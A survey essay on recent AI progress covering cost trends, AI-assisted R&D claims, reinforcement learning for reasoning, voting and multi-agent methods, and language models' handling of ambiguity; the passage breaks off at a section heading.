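The strongest recent evidence for the role of better methods is the falling price of AI performance. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam with PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates this as a 725-fold drop. This is an extreme case, since the average rate would give a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months.

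Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of a given score on these tests is falling six times faster than the cost of computing. Cheaper hardware therefore explains only a small part of the drop, and most of it must come from other sources, mainly models that do more with each operation. For any ability these tests measure, machines needed more computing power for a while, but that stopped being true very quickly.

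However, the price covers running the models but not training them, and part of the saving at run time comes from using more compute in training. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss if it trained on 2.6 times as much text. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it as common practice to deliberately train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter so that they are cheap to run.

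Small models can also learn from large ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for companies with less compute to keep up: training on text generated by a rival's model, copying the leaders' inventions, and out-inventing them. Only the last could put a company ahead. When a cheap model has learned from an expensive one, the cost of training the cheap model understates how much computing its abilities required. The price trend is therefore good evidence that an ability gets cheap once somebody has reached it, but not of how cheaply anyone could have reached it first.

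### How developers explain their progress in 2026

Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, scored above the steady upward trend in Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities. DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In its safety report on the model (2026), DeepMind found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". In July, Alphabet had called the training run for Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to FutureSearch.

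DeepMind was mainly asking whether AI had started to speed up its own development. Its alternative explanation was "more compute and organizational investment", and it didn't say how much was due to each. A larger team presumably also invents better methods. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the Gemini 4 models, as Faisal (2026) reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. AI could be doing a lot of the work without raising the overall pace if the remaining work is getting harder, but Kavukcuoglu also credited it with faster releases.

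Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI doing research work. Anthropic had most of the best evidence removed before publication, so readers can't check this.

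The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI research would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Everything else, including larger training runs and human researchers, would account for the remaining 1.18, or about 62% of the total.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks even this gives AI too much credit, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing used for experiments. Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to buy more compute for them, and counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Neither a scaling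 law nor the size of the final training run captures the benefit of running more experiments, which is similar to Moravec's point about trying more schemes.

Individual jumps are also hard to explain. Anthropic's Claude Mythos did much better than the trend predicted, and Anthropic attributed this to advances its researchers made without much help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a larger training run as another likely cause and quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOPs. That would be about 1,700 times Chinchilla's training compute. Outsiders generally have to guess at such figures, because AI companies have good commercial reasons not to publish them.

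### Predictions that 2026 could test

In 2024 and 2025 many people thought that more training compute would soon stop improving models. The investment firm Bridgewater (2025) describes how OpenAI and others had trouble getting good results from larger training runs. It thought Google had solved the problem with Gemini 3, the first model since GPT-4o to make effective use of much more compute in its main training run. Albanie predicted at the end of 2025 that no plateau was near.

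The optimists were right about the pace of progress, which in 2026 was at least as fast as before on both METR's figures and DeepMind's more cautious ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Argon reached 166 on Epoch AI's independent capabilities index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If DeepMind's October account is correct, Argon's score came mainly from more investment, without any significant speed-up from AI.

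Sutton's claim in *The Bitter Lesson* is harder to assess because it gives no dates. Nothing in 2026 contradicted it, but a five-year pause in progress while somebody invented a better method wouldn't have contradicted it either.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, was the best-known skeptic. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that 100 times the scale would transform everything, and he thought that models generalize far worse than people do. He expected existing methods to keep improving for a while, and they did, though people sometimes quote him as predicting that progress would stop. His view that research would matter more also looks fairly good, given how much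 of the acceleration METR traced to research. But if DeepMind's account is right, he underrated how much could still come from bigger training runs. Tests with unfamiliar tasks are needed to determine whether generalization is still the main weakness, because an overall index can't show this.

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability in every area. The past year hasn't tested this view, because every leading developer changed its methods and data while adding compute. AI didn't stall during that time, but respondents weren't asked whether it would.

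A newer argument for compute doesn't depend on models continuing to improve. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, by a team that included its co-founder Shane Legg. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the paper considers what happens if models reach human level and then stop improving. If a company could run 1,000 copies at first and ten times as many each year, it would have 100 million after five years. *From AGI to ASI* argues that so many fast workers with shared knowledge would be superintelligent as a group. This depends on more run-time compute rather than more training compute, and it assumes that a very large number of human-level attempts can together produce something better than any one of them.

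## Longer reasoning and many attempts at once

Developers can use run-time compute for one long chain of reasoning or for many separate attempts. In a long chain, a model can build on its earlier steps and correct them. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so a thousand take no longer than the slowest one, but none can use another's results.

### How models learn to reason for longer

Reasoning models write out their work before they answer. They try an approach, check the result and start again if it looks wrong. Developers train this habit with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. In math and programming, the reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or tests the code.

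The model makes several attempts at each training problem, and each attempt earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In a common version of the method, the training program then calculates

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, reasoning habits develop during this training without anyone programming them in.

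Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how training changed a small open model's performance on 120 problems from the AIME, an American high-school math contest. Training increased the average length of the model's answers from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500. The word "Wait" went from appearing 0.3 times per answer to 5.7 times. The share of problems the model solved on one attempt rose from 10% to 19%.

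Longer reasoning has diminishing returns, and how soon they set in depends on the task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. Average accuracy was 29% with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens, 42% with 1,000 and 43% with 10,000. Harder problems can benefit from far more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, raised the limit on expert-level math problems from 1 million tokens to 10 million and let models submit repeatedly. Six models solved about 12 percentage points more of the problems on average, but this figure is rough because there were only 12 problems.

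### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
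| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If success is ten times rarer, it therefore takes ten times as much run-time compute, and if p is zero, no number of attempts will help. Better models are therefore very valuable, since raising p from 0.01% to 1% cuts the number of attempts needed from 30,000 to 300.

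### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

At p = 1%, 300 attempts produce three correct answers on average, and picking one answer at random will still be right only 1% of the time. Getting the full benefit of the 95% chance that at least one attempt is correct requires a verifier, a procedure that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, such as a proof checker or a test suite.

Without a verifier, the usual method is to hold a vote among the attempts, which means keeping the most common answer. This works well when mistakes are scattered. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 5%, the right answer will almost always win a vote among 300 attempts. But if 40% of attempts make the same mistake and 30% are still right, the mistake will win about 98% of the time. A single attempt would be right 30% of the time, so the extra computing makes the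 result much worse.

On hard questions, a model's attempts often share the same mistakes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. Voting across attempts backfired on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other.

Using different models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

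A more careful way of choosing could in principle recover some of those lost answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried giving more weight to answers a model seemed confident about, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test clearly beat a plain vote. A model can also review the vote and overrule it, but *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out that this can replace a right answer with a wrong one. It found that methods that only choose among existing answers are limited by how often the right one is missing.

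### Attempts that resemble each other

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model are often similar. Suppose only one of two strategies can solve a problem, and it works on 2% of attempts. A model that picks a strategy at random each time has a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Another model uses the same strategy for every attempt at a given problem, and for half of such problems it picks the wrong one. Its average success rate per attempt is also 1%, but 300 attempts solve only about 50% of the problems.

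In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) found this pattern in Countdown, a game in which players combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 16 from 10, 10, 4 and 6 with (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. The researchers trained models on examples of two search methods. Depth-first search follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another, while breadth-first search compares many first steps before going further. On many problems, the models used one method almost exclusively, even when the training data contained equal numbers of examples of both.

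Wu and colleagues then trained a separate model for each method and gave each model half of the attempts. (They also tried a single model with a label telling it which method to use.) If the methods succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of solving a problem becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) × (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

With 1,024 attempts, splitting them this way raised the share of problems solved by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on problems that suited only one of the methods. The researchers also taught a model to reason in the styles of two stronger models and split its attempts between the styles. After this training, the model solved as many 2025 AIME problems with 256 attempts as it did with 1,024 after standard training.

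A change in training therefore had the same effect as using four times as much compute at run time. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the saving may be different for larger ones. A problem also counts as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt that is.

Reasoning can make mistakes more alike. Althoubi ran two open models with reasoning switched on and off, which keeps the parameters the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one math test, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also prevented many mistakes, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. These two effects roughly offset each other, so voting helped about as much with reasoning on as with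 it off.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Extra attempts cannot help if p is zero, so it matters whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it never could before or only makes rare successes more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

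Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but given 300 attempts at each problem, the base model would very probably solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

To check whether base models were reaching the right numbers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school math questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. But training a model on a stronger model's reasoning did expand what it could solve.

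*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by making the steps of a solution more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. Without this training, the model would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a one-in-a-million success counts as an ability.

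The training has trouble with the hardest problems because, when every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving models worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what they could solve, and then using reinforcement learning. They did this three times, with new problems each time. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The limit can therefore move, but the improvement also needed information from outside the model, because the worked solutions came from a teacher.

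Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the trained model's improvement comes from a few decisions. They let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, about 4% of the time. With one attempt per problem, this recovered 90% of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, though the combination used more computation per attempt because both models had to run.

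The base model evidently had most of the skills it needed but was bad at choosing when to use them. That supports Yue's side of the dispute, at least for this kind of training on small models. A few good choices can still determine whether a model solves a problem.

### Teams of agents

Agents are models that can take actions, such as running code or searching the web. Several agents can divide up a job. Tran and Kiela compared five designs:

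- A planner breaks the question into steps, and workers do them in order.
- A planner gives workers separate parts to do at the same time.
- Workers have different roles, such as solving the problem or looking for pitfalls.
- Two workers answer separately and criticize each other's answers.
- Several workers answer separately and a judge picks one of the answers.

With 1,000 reasoning tokens in total, a single agent got 42% of the questions right and the teams got 33% to 39%. With 10,000, the single agent got 43% and the best team got 42%. A single agent keeps all its findings in one place, while agents in a team have to pass theirs on in messages, and a message cannot contain more information about the answer than its sender had. Teams did better when the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, probably because working in separate steps made it easier to filter out the noise.

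Many reported gains from teams come partly from extra computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reexamined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of them, the team was no longer ahead when the single model could also make several attempts.

Whether adding agents helps depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with matched computing. A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, where the work splits easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit for computer chips, but adding agents can also make the result worse.

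Programming is a good test of parallel work because a large program has many parts, but they have to work together. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs and scored them with hidden tests. An agent either worked alone or could hand parts of the job to as many as 20 subagents, which worked on the same files but kept their own conversations. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

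Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because they checked more of the work. On one hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while with subagents it reached 77%. Lyu and colleagues then instructed the single agent to study how the original program behaved before writing its own version and to check every recorded behavior. It reached 75% at a fraction of the cost of using subagents, which suggests that their advantage had come mostly from checking rather than from working in parallel. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

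Teams do much better when a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up code and writing computer-checkable proofs. Agents in a team could share notes on a forum. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On one proof task, the best team scored 55 out of 100, while the best separate agent scored 19.

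On a machine-learning task, teams of ten agents sharing the forum scored 79 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69. Both groups had the same model, number of agents and time, so this is good evidence that connecting parallel agents can improve their results.

Bigger teams did not keep improving, however. Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Their explanation is that keeping the best result benefits from variation. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N results is expected to be roughly

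μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Sharing notes raises the average quality of results, but one large team produces only one result, while several separate teams provide more to choose from. The gain from having more results also grows slowly. Going from 10 results to 100 raises the expected best by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by less. DeepMind's scenario of 100 million copies would therefore need a good way of organizing them as well as the chips to run them.

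### Tasks without a reliable check

When a program can check the answers, more compute at run time can make a system succeed dependably at tasks it would otherwise rarely get right. This supports the claim that more computing closes the gap with humans in much of mathematics and programming, including the search for proofs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other signals that a program can provide, such as whether a plan satisfies its constraints or how well a design performs in a simulator. Most ambiguous or open-ended tasks have no such check. For example, a program cannot reliably determine whether a condolence letter will comfort its recipient.

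McFadyen and colleagues measured how much feedback helps models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When models could resubmit answers and learned whether each one was right, their scores rose by 25 percentage points over their first submissions. Without feedback, scores rose by only 9 points. Even the 9-point gain overstates the practical benefit, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later switched to a wrong answer.

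Models most often replaced good answers with worse ones on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that uses criteria written by doctors. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million improved their scores by only 0.3 points on average, though other ways of using the tokens might work better.

Voting among several attempts doesn't help when they all misread a situation in the same way. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a model on questions about things that videos imply without showing. A vote among three runs scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% for one ordinary run. The runs often shared a mistake, such as counting a person twice because they appeared in two shots.

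When there is no way to check answers during training, developers can reward the answers people prefer, but people may prefer an answer that sounds good to one that is right. Reasoning also cannot resolve some ambiguities. Three hundred copies of a model can vote on what a colleague meant by "next Friday", but they would have to ask the colleague to be sure.

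## Ambiguous language and unclear requests

When a colleague writes "next Friday" on a Wednesday, they could mean in two days or in nine. Noticing that both readings are possible is called detecting an ambiguity. Using context to choose the intended reading is called resolving it. For example, a reader who knows that the colleague is away this week can tell that they mean the later date. Someone who has to plan before getting an answer should also assign each date the right probability. If this colleague means the later date seven times out of ten, its probability is 70%.

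A system can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, and more computing power does not help equally with all three.

### Choosing the intended reading

Even very small language models can learn to resolve ambiguous words. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) created ambiguous words by merging pairs of unrelated ones, so that "structalade", for example, replaced both "structure" and "marmalade". They merged up to 50 pairs in collections of recipes and children's stories, then trained six-layer networks from scratch on the altered text. The networks represented a merged word differently depending on which original word it stood for, so they had learned to tell the two meanings apart from the surrounding words.

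The networks got worse at predicting the merged words and the text around them, but their overall accuracy rose. This rise does not mean that ambiguity makes language easier, because merging words leaves fewer to choose from, and an invented word like "structalade" takes up several tokens, the later of which are probably easy to guess.

Larger models can usually tell whom an ordinary pronoun refers to when the text contains the necessary clue. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,930 sentences that mention two people and then refer to one of them with a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the meaning favors one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." When the researchers simply asked, for example, who wanted to ask a question, GPT-4o chose the favored person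 88% of the time and Llama 90%.

### Noticing that the context settles nothing

The other half of the sentences are ambiguous, such as "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon." Asked the same plain question, GPT-4o pointed out the ambiguity 23% of the time and Llama only 4%. Shore and colleagues then tried prompts that invited the models to answer "ambiguous". They also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

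| Who answered, and how | Ambiguous sentences detected | Clear sentences answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People, on a five-point scale | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 23% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, option to answer "ambiguous" | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether the context resolves the ambiguity | over 99% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 4% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, option to answer "ambiguous" after step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 43% |
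| o3, option to answer "ambiguous" | 73% | 42% |

The prompts seem to have changed how readily a model answered "ambiguous" more than how well it could distinguish ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. With the same prompt, o3 did no better than GPT-4o, despite using more compute at run time.

The scoring overstates how well people did. They could answer "definitely Matthew", "probably Matthew", "mostly ambiguous", "probably Joshua" or "definitely Joshua". An answer of "probably Matthew" counted as correct if the sentence favored Matthew, and as detecting the ambiguity if the sentence was ambiguous. Someone who always answered "probably" and named the favored person where there was one would have scored 100% on both measures. Only 51% of the human answers to clear sentences were "definitely" the favored person. Even with this scoring, people missed about a fifth of the ambiguities and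 failed to pick the favored person in nearly a quarter of the clear sentences.

People still had an advantage. When the models used the same five-point scale, their answers changed little between clear and ambiguous sentences, while people moved strongly toward the middle of the scale for the ambiguous ones. Shore and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards confident guesses, as it does on factual questions, and because a model shares no physical or social surroundings with its user. The second reason probably matters less in this experiment, because the people were also reading isolated sentences about strangers. Their experience of everyday life may still have helped them.

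Some evidence suggests that models contain information about ambiguity that they do not use in their answers. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. One test sentence was "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person could have the telescope. Changing "telescope" to "dress" removes the ambiguity, because a dress is not used for seeing. When asked whether sentences like these were ambiguous, the models were right 36% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make the same judgment from the numbers inside two of the models. It was right about 90% of the time.

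If these models already represent the information, they don't need more parameters to do so. But the probe's test covered only 142 variations of the telescope sentence. The probe may just have learned which words name things people can see with, which is much easier than recognizing ambiguity in general.

### Does size help with detection?

*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared open models over a wide range of sizes. The researchers collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and wrote clear versions of each. In one ambiguous sentence, a boy in a park admires the beautiful *dujuan* (either a cuckoo or an azalea) on a branch. The models had to judge whether each sentence was ambiguous, either with no help or after seeing similar sentences with the correct answers. The scores below give equal weight to ambiguous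 and clear sentences, and random guessing would get roughly 50.

| Model | Parameters | No help | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 46 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 36 | 53 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 43 | 56 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 50 | 58 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 55 | 61 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 55 | 70 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 43 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 63 | 87 |

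Larger models were not reliably better without examples, but when examples were given, the score rose with every increase in size within a family, and the largest model did best. Size therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting models better use information about what counts as ambiguous. The two largest models also reasoned before answering, so the table does not separate the effects of size and reasoning.

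A classifier with 109 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-R1, scored 92 after training on labeled sentences from the collection. But the classifier also received information such as the length of each sentence. Removing an ambiguity often means adding words, so the classifier may have partly learned that longer sentences tend to be clear. Its score is therefore not strong evidence that detecting ambiguity takes little computing.

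Larger models and reasoning models were also better at listing the possible meanings, but none produced exactly the same set as the human annotators. Models tended to commit to a single meaning when asked what a sentence meant. When asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, the reasoning models often said yes even if it was clear. The models were overconfident in both cases, although the annotators' judgments are also open to dispute.

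A larger test in Chinese found less benefit from model size. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave 5,712 sentences to twelve open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most did about as well as random guessing, and neither larger nor newer models were reliably better. Reasoning step by step usually made their answers more balanced between yes and no. The researchers also read the reasoning of the largest Qwen3 model they tested, which sometimes wrote out both readings of a sentence, rated one as less natural, and concluded that the sentence was unambiguous. In those cases it had found the ambiguity but answered as if asked for the most likely reading.

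### The curse of ambiguity

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) showed in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that the more tokens could plausibly come next in a text, the harder it is for a language model to learn their probabilities.

They acknowledge that they use "ambiguity" more broadly than linguists do. By their measure, "My sister's favorite color is" is highly ambiguous, although its meaning is clear, while "I saw her duck" is hardly ambiguous, because the next token is probably a period whether she owns a bird or lowered her head. Their results therefore apply directly to predicting text but only indirectly to sentences with two meanings.

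They measure ambiguity by the effective support size, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. If k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, the size is k. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the size is about 1.4, because the second token is unlikely. The error they study is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, so it excludes the uncertainty a perfect predictor would still have.

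Most of their mathematics concerns the last step of a language model. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of h numbers called an embedding. The model also has a list of h numbers for each of the d tokens in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It then converts all the scores into probabilities.

**Storage.** Suppose the model has to store the right probabilities for n different contexts, meaning n different preceding texts. A simple way is to add each context's embedding to the lists of the k tokens that can follow it. When one of these contexts comes up again, the right tokens get high scores, but the other stored contexts interfere because their embeddings partly overlap with this one. Each stored context changes the lists of k tokens, so the variance of this interference is about nk/(hd). Recall works as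 long as the interference stays below a fixed level, which gives

number of contexts the model can store ∝ hd/k

The product hd is the number of parameters in this step. Doubling the number of plausible tokens halves the number of contexts the same parameters can store. Zucchet and colleagues proved that no other way of setting the parameters can do much better.

**Embedding size.** The embedding must also have enough numbers to single out any set of k tokens. If h is 2, we can picture the tokens as points around a circle and the embedding as an arrow from the center. Pointing the arrow at a token gives that token the highest score. Pointing it between two neighbors gives both of them the highest score. But the model can't single out two tokens on opposite sides of the circle, because any arrow that favors them equally favors some token between them even more. Singling out any pair takes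 four dimensions, and in general

h ≥ 2k

This is enough only if the earlier layers produce ideal embeddings. If the embeddings are slightly off, the required size increases by a further factor that depends on the logarithm of d/k.

**Learning speed.** When k tokens are equally likely, each one is the next token in only 1/k of the examples. Let g be the gap between the scores of plausible and implausible tokens, and let t be the training time. Starting from equal scores, the gap follows

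(k²/d)(e^g − 1) + (k(d − k)/d)g = t

Early in training, g is about t/k, so progress is a tenth as fast in a context with ten plausible tokens as in one with a single plausible token. Late in training, the remaining error is about k(d − k)/(td), which is nearly proportional to k when k is much smaller than d.

**Sampling noise.** The equation assumes that training shows the model the true probabilities. In fact, each example shows it only one token. If a sentence ends in "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, every example pushes the model toward one word and away from the other, so its probabilities keep wobbling around 50%. This leaves an average error of

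(k − 1)/4k

which is zero when only one token is possible and approaches 1/4 as k grows.

The table applies these results to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The training times come from the equation for g and ignore sampling noise.

| Plausible tokens (k) | Contexts stored, compared with k = 1 | Minimum embedding size | Training time to reach an error of 0.01, compared with k = 1 | Error from sampling noise |
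|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 times | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 20 | 10 times | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 2,000 | 920 times | 0.250 |

Chinchilla was in effect choosing among about seven tokens on average, so the row for k = 10 is closest to ordinary text. The start of a person's name may leave far more possible tokens. The minimum embedding size probably doesn't seriously limit large models. GPT-3's embeddings have 12,288 numbers, which in the ideal case is enough for about 6,000 equally likely tokens. The noise figures assume that training adjusts the parameters in steps of constant size. Developers usually shrink the steps toward the end of training, which reduces the noise.

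### Testing the theory on whole models

To test whether complete language models behave this way, Zucchet and colleagues generated text in which each word depended only on the two before it, using word frequencies from children's stories. This let them compare a model's probabilities with the true ones for every pair of words. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of this text. Among word pairs that appeared equally often, the network made larger errors on those with a larger number of plausible next words. It consistently gave too much probability to words that could not come next.

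They then changed one part of the setup at a time. More parameters or more training reduced the error about equally for clear and ambiguous contexts. Larger embeddings reduced it mostly for ambiguous contexts, as did training on the true probabilities instead of single sampled words, which removes sampling noise. They saw no sign of the slow start that the theory predicts for ambiguous contexts, probably because even their shortest training run had passed that stage.

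These results only partly support the claim about resources. More parameters and training help with ambiguous contexts, but no more than with other contexts, so the ambiguous ones remain harder. Training on the true probabilities helps specifically with ambiguity, but nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text. Developers can train a small model on a larger model's probabilities, but the small model then also learns the larger one's mistakes.

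For natural text, the researchers used OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They treated the 13-billion-parameter model's probabilities as the truth and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter model's probabilities differed from them. They estimated how common each context was by counting similar embeddings in 100,000 passages. Among equally common contexts, the two models again differed more when more tokens were plausible. The exceptions were some rare contexts in which both models could copy a pattern from earlier in the passage.

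This test is weaker than the one on artificial text. The 13-billion-parameter model is far from perfect, so a difference between the two models could come from an error in either one, and errors they share don't show up. Similarity between embeddings is also only a rough guide to how often similar contexts appeared in the models' training data.

Zucchet and colleagues conclude that scaling reduces the problem "but only asymptotically", meaning the extra error keeps shrinking as models grow but never reaches zero. That doesn't rule out human-level handling of ambiguity, because people also make mistakes. The researchers mention the paradox of choice, a finding from psychology that people decide more slowly, choose less well and are less satisfied when they have more good options.

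### Training that narrows the choice

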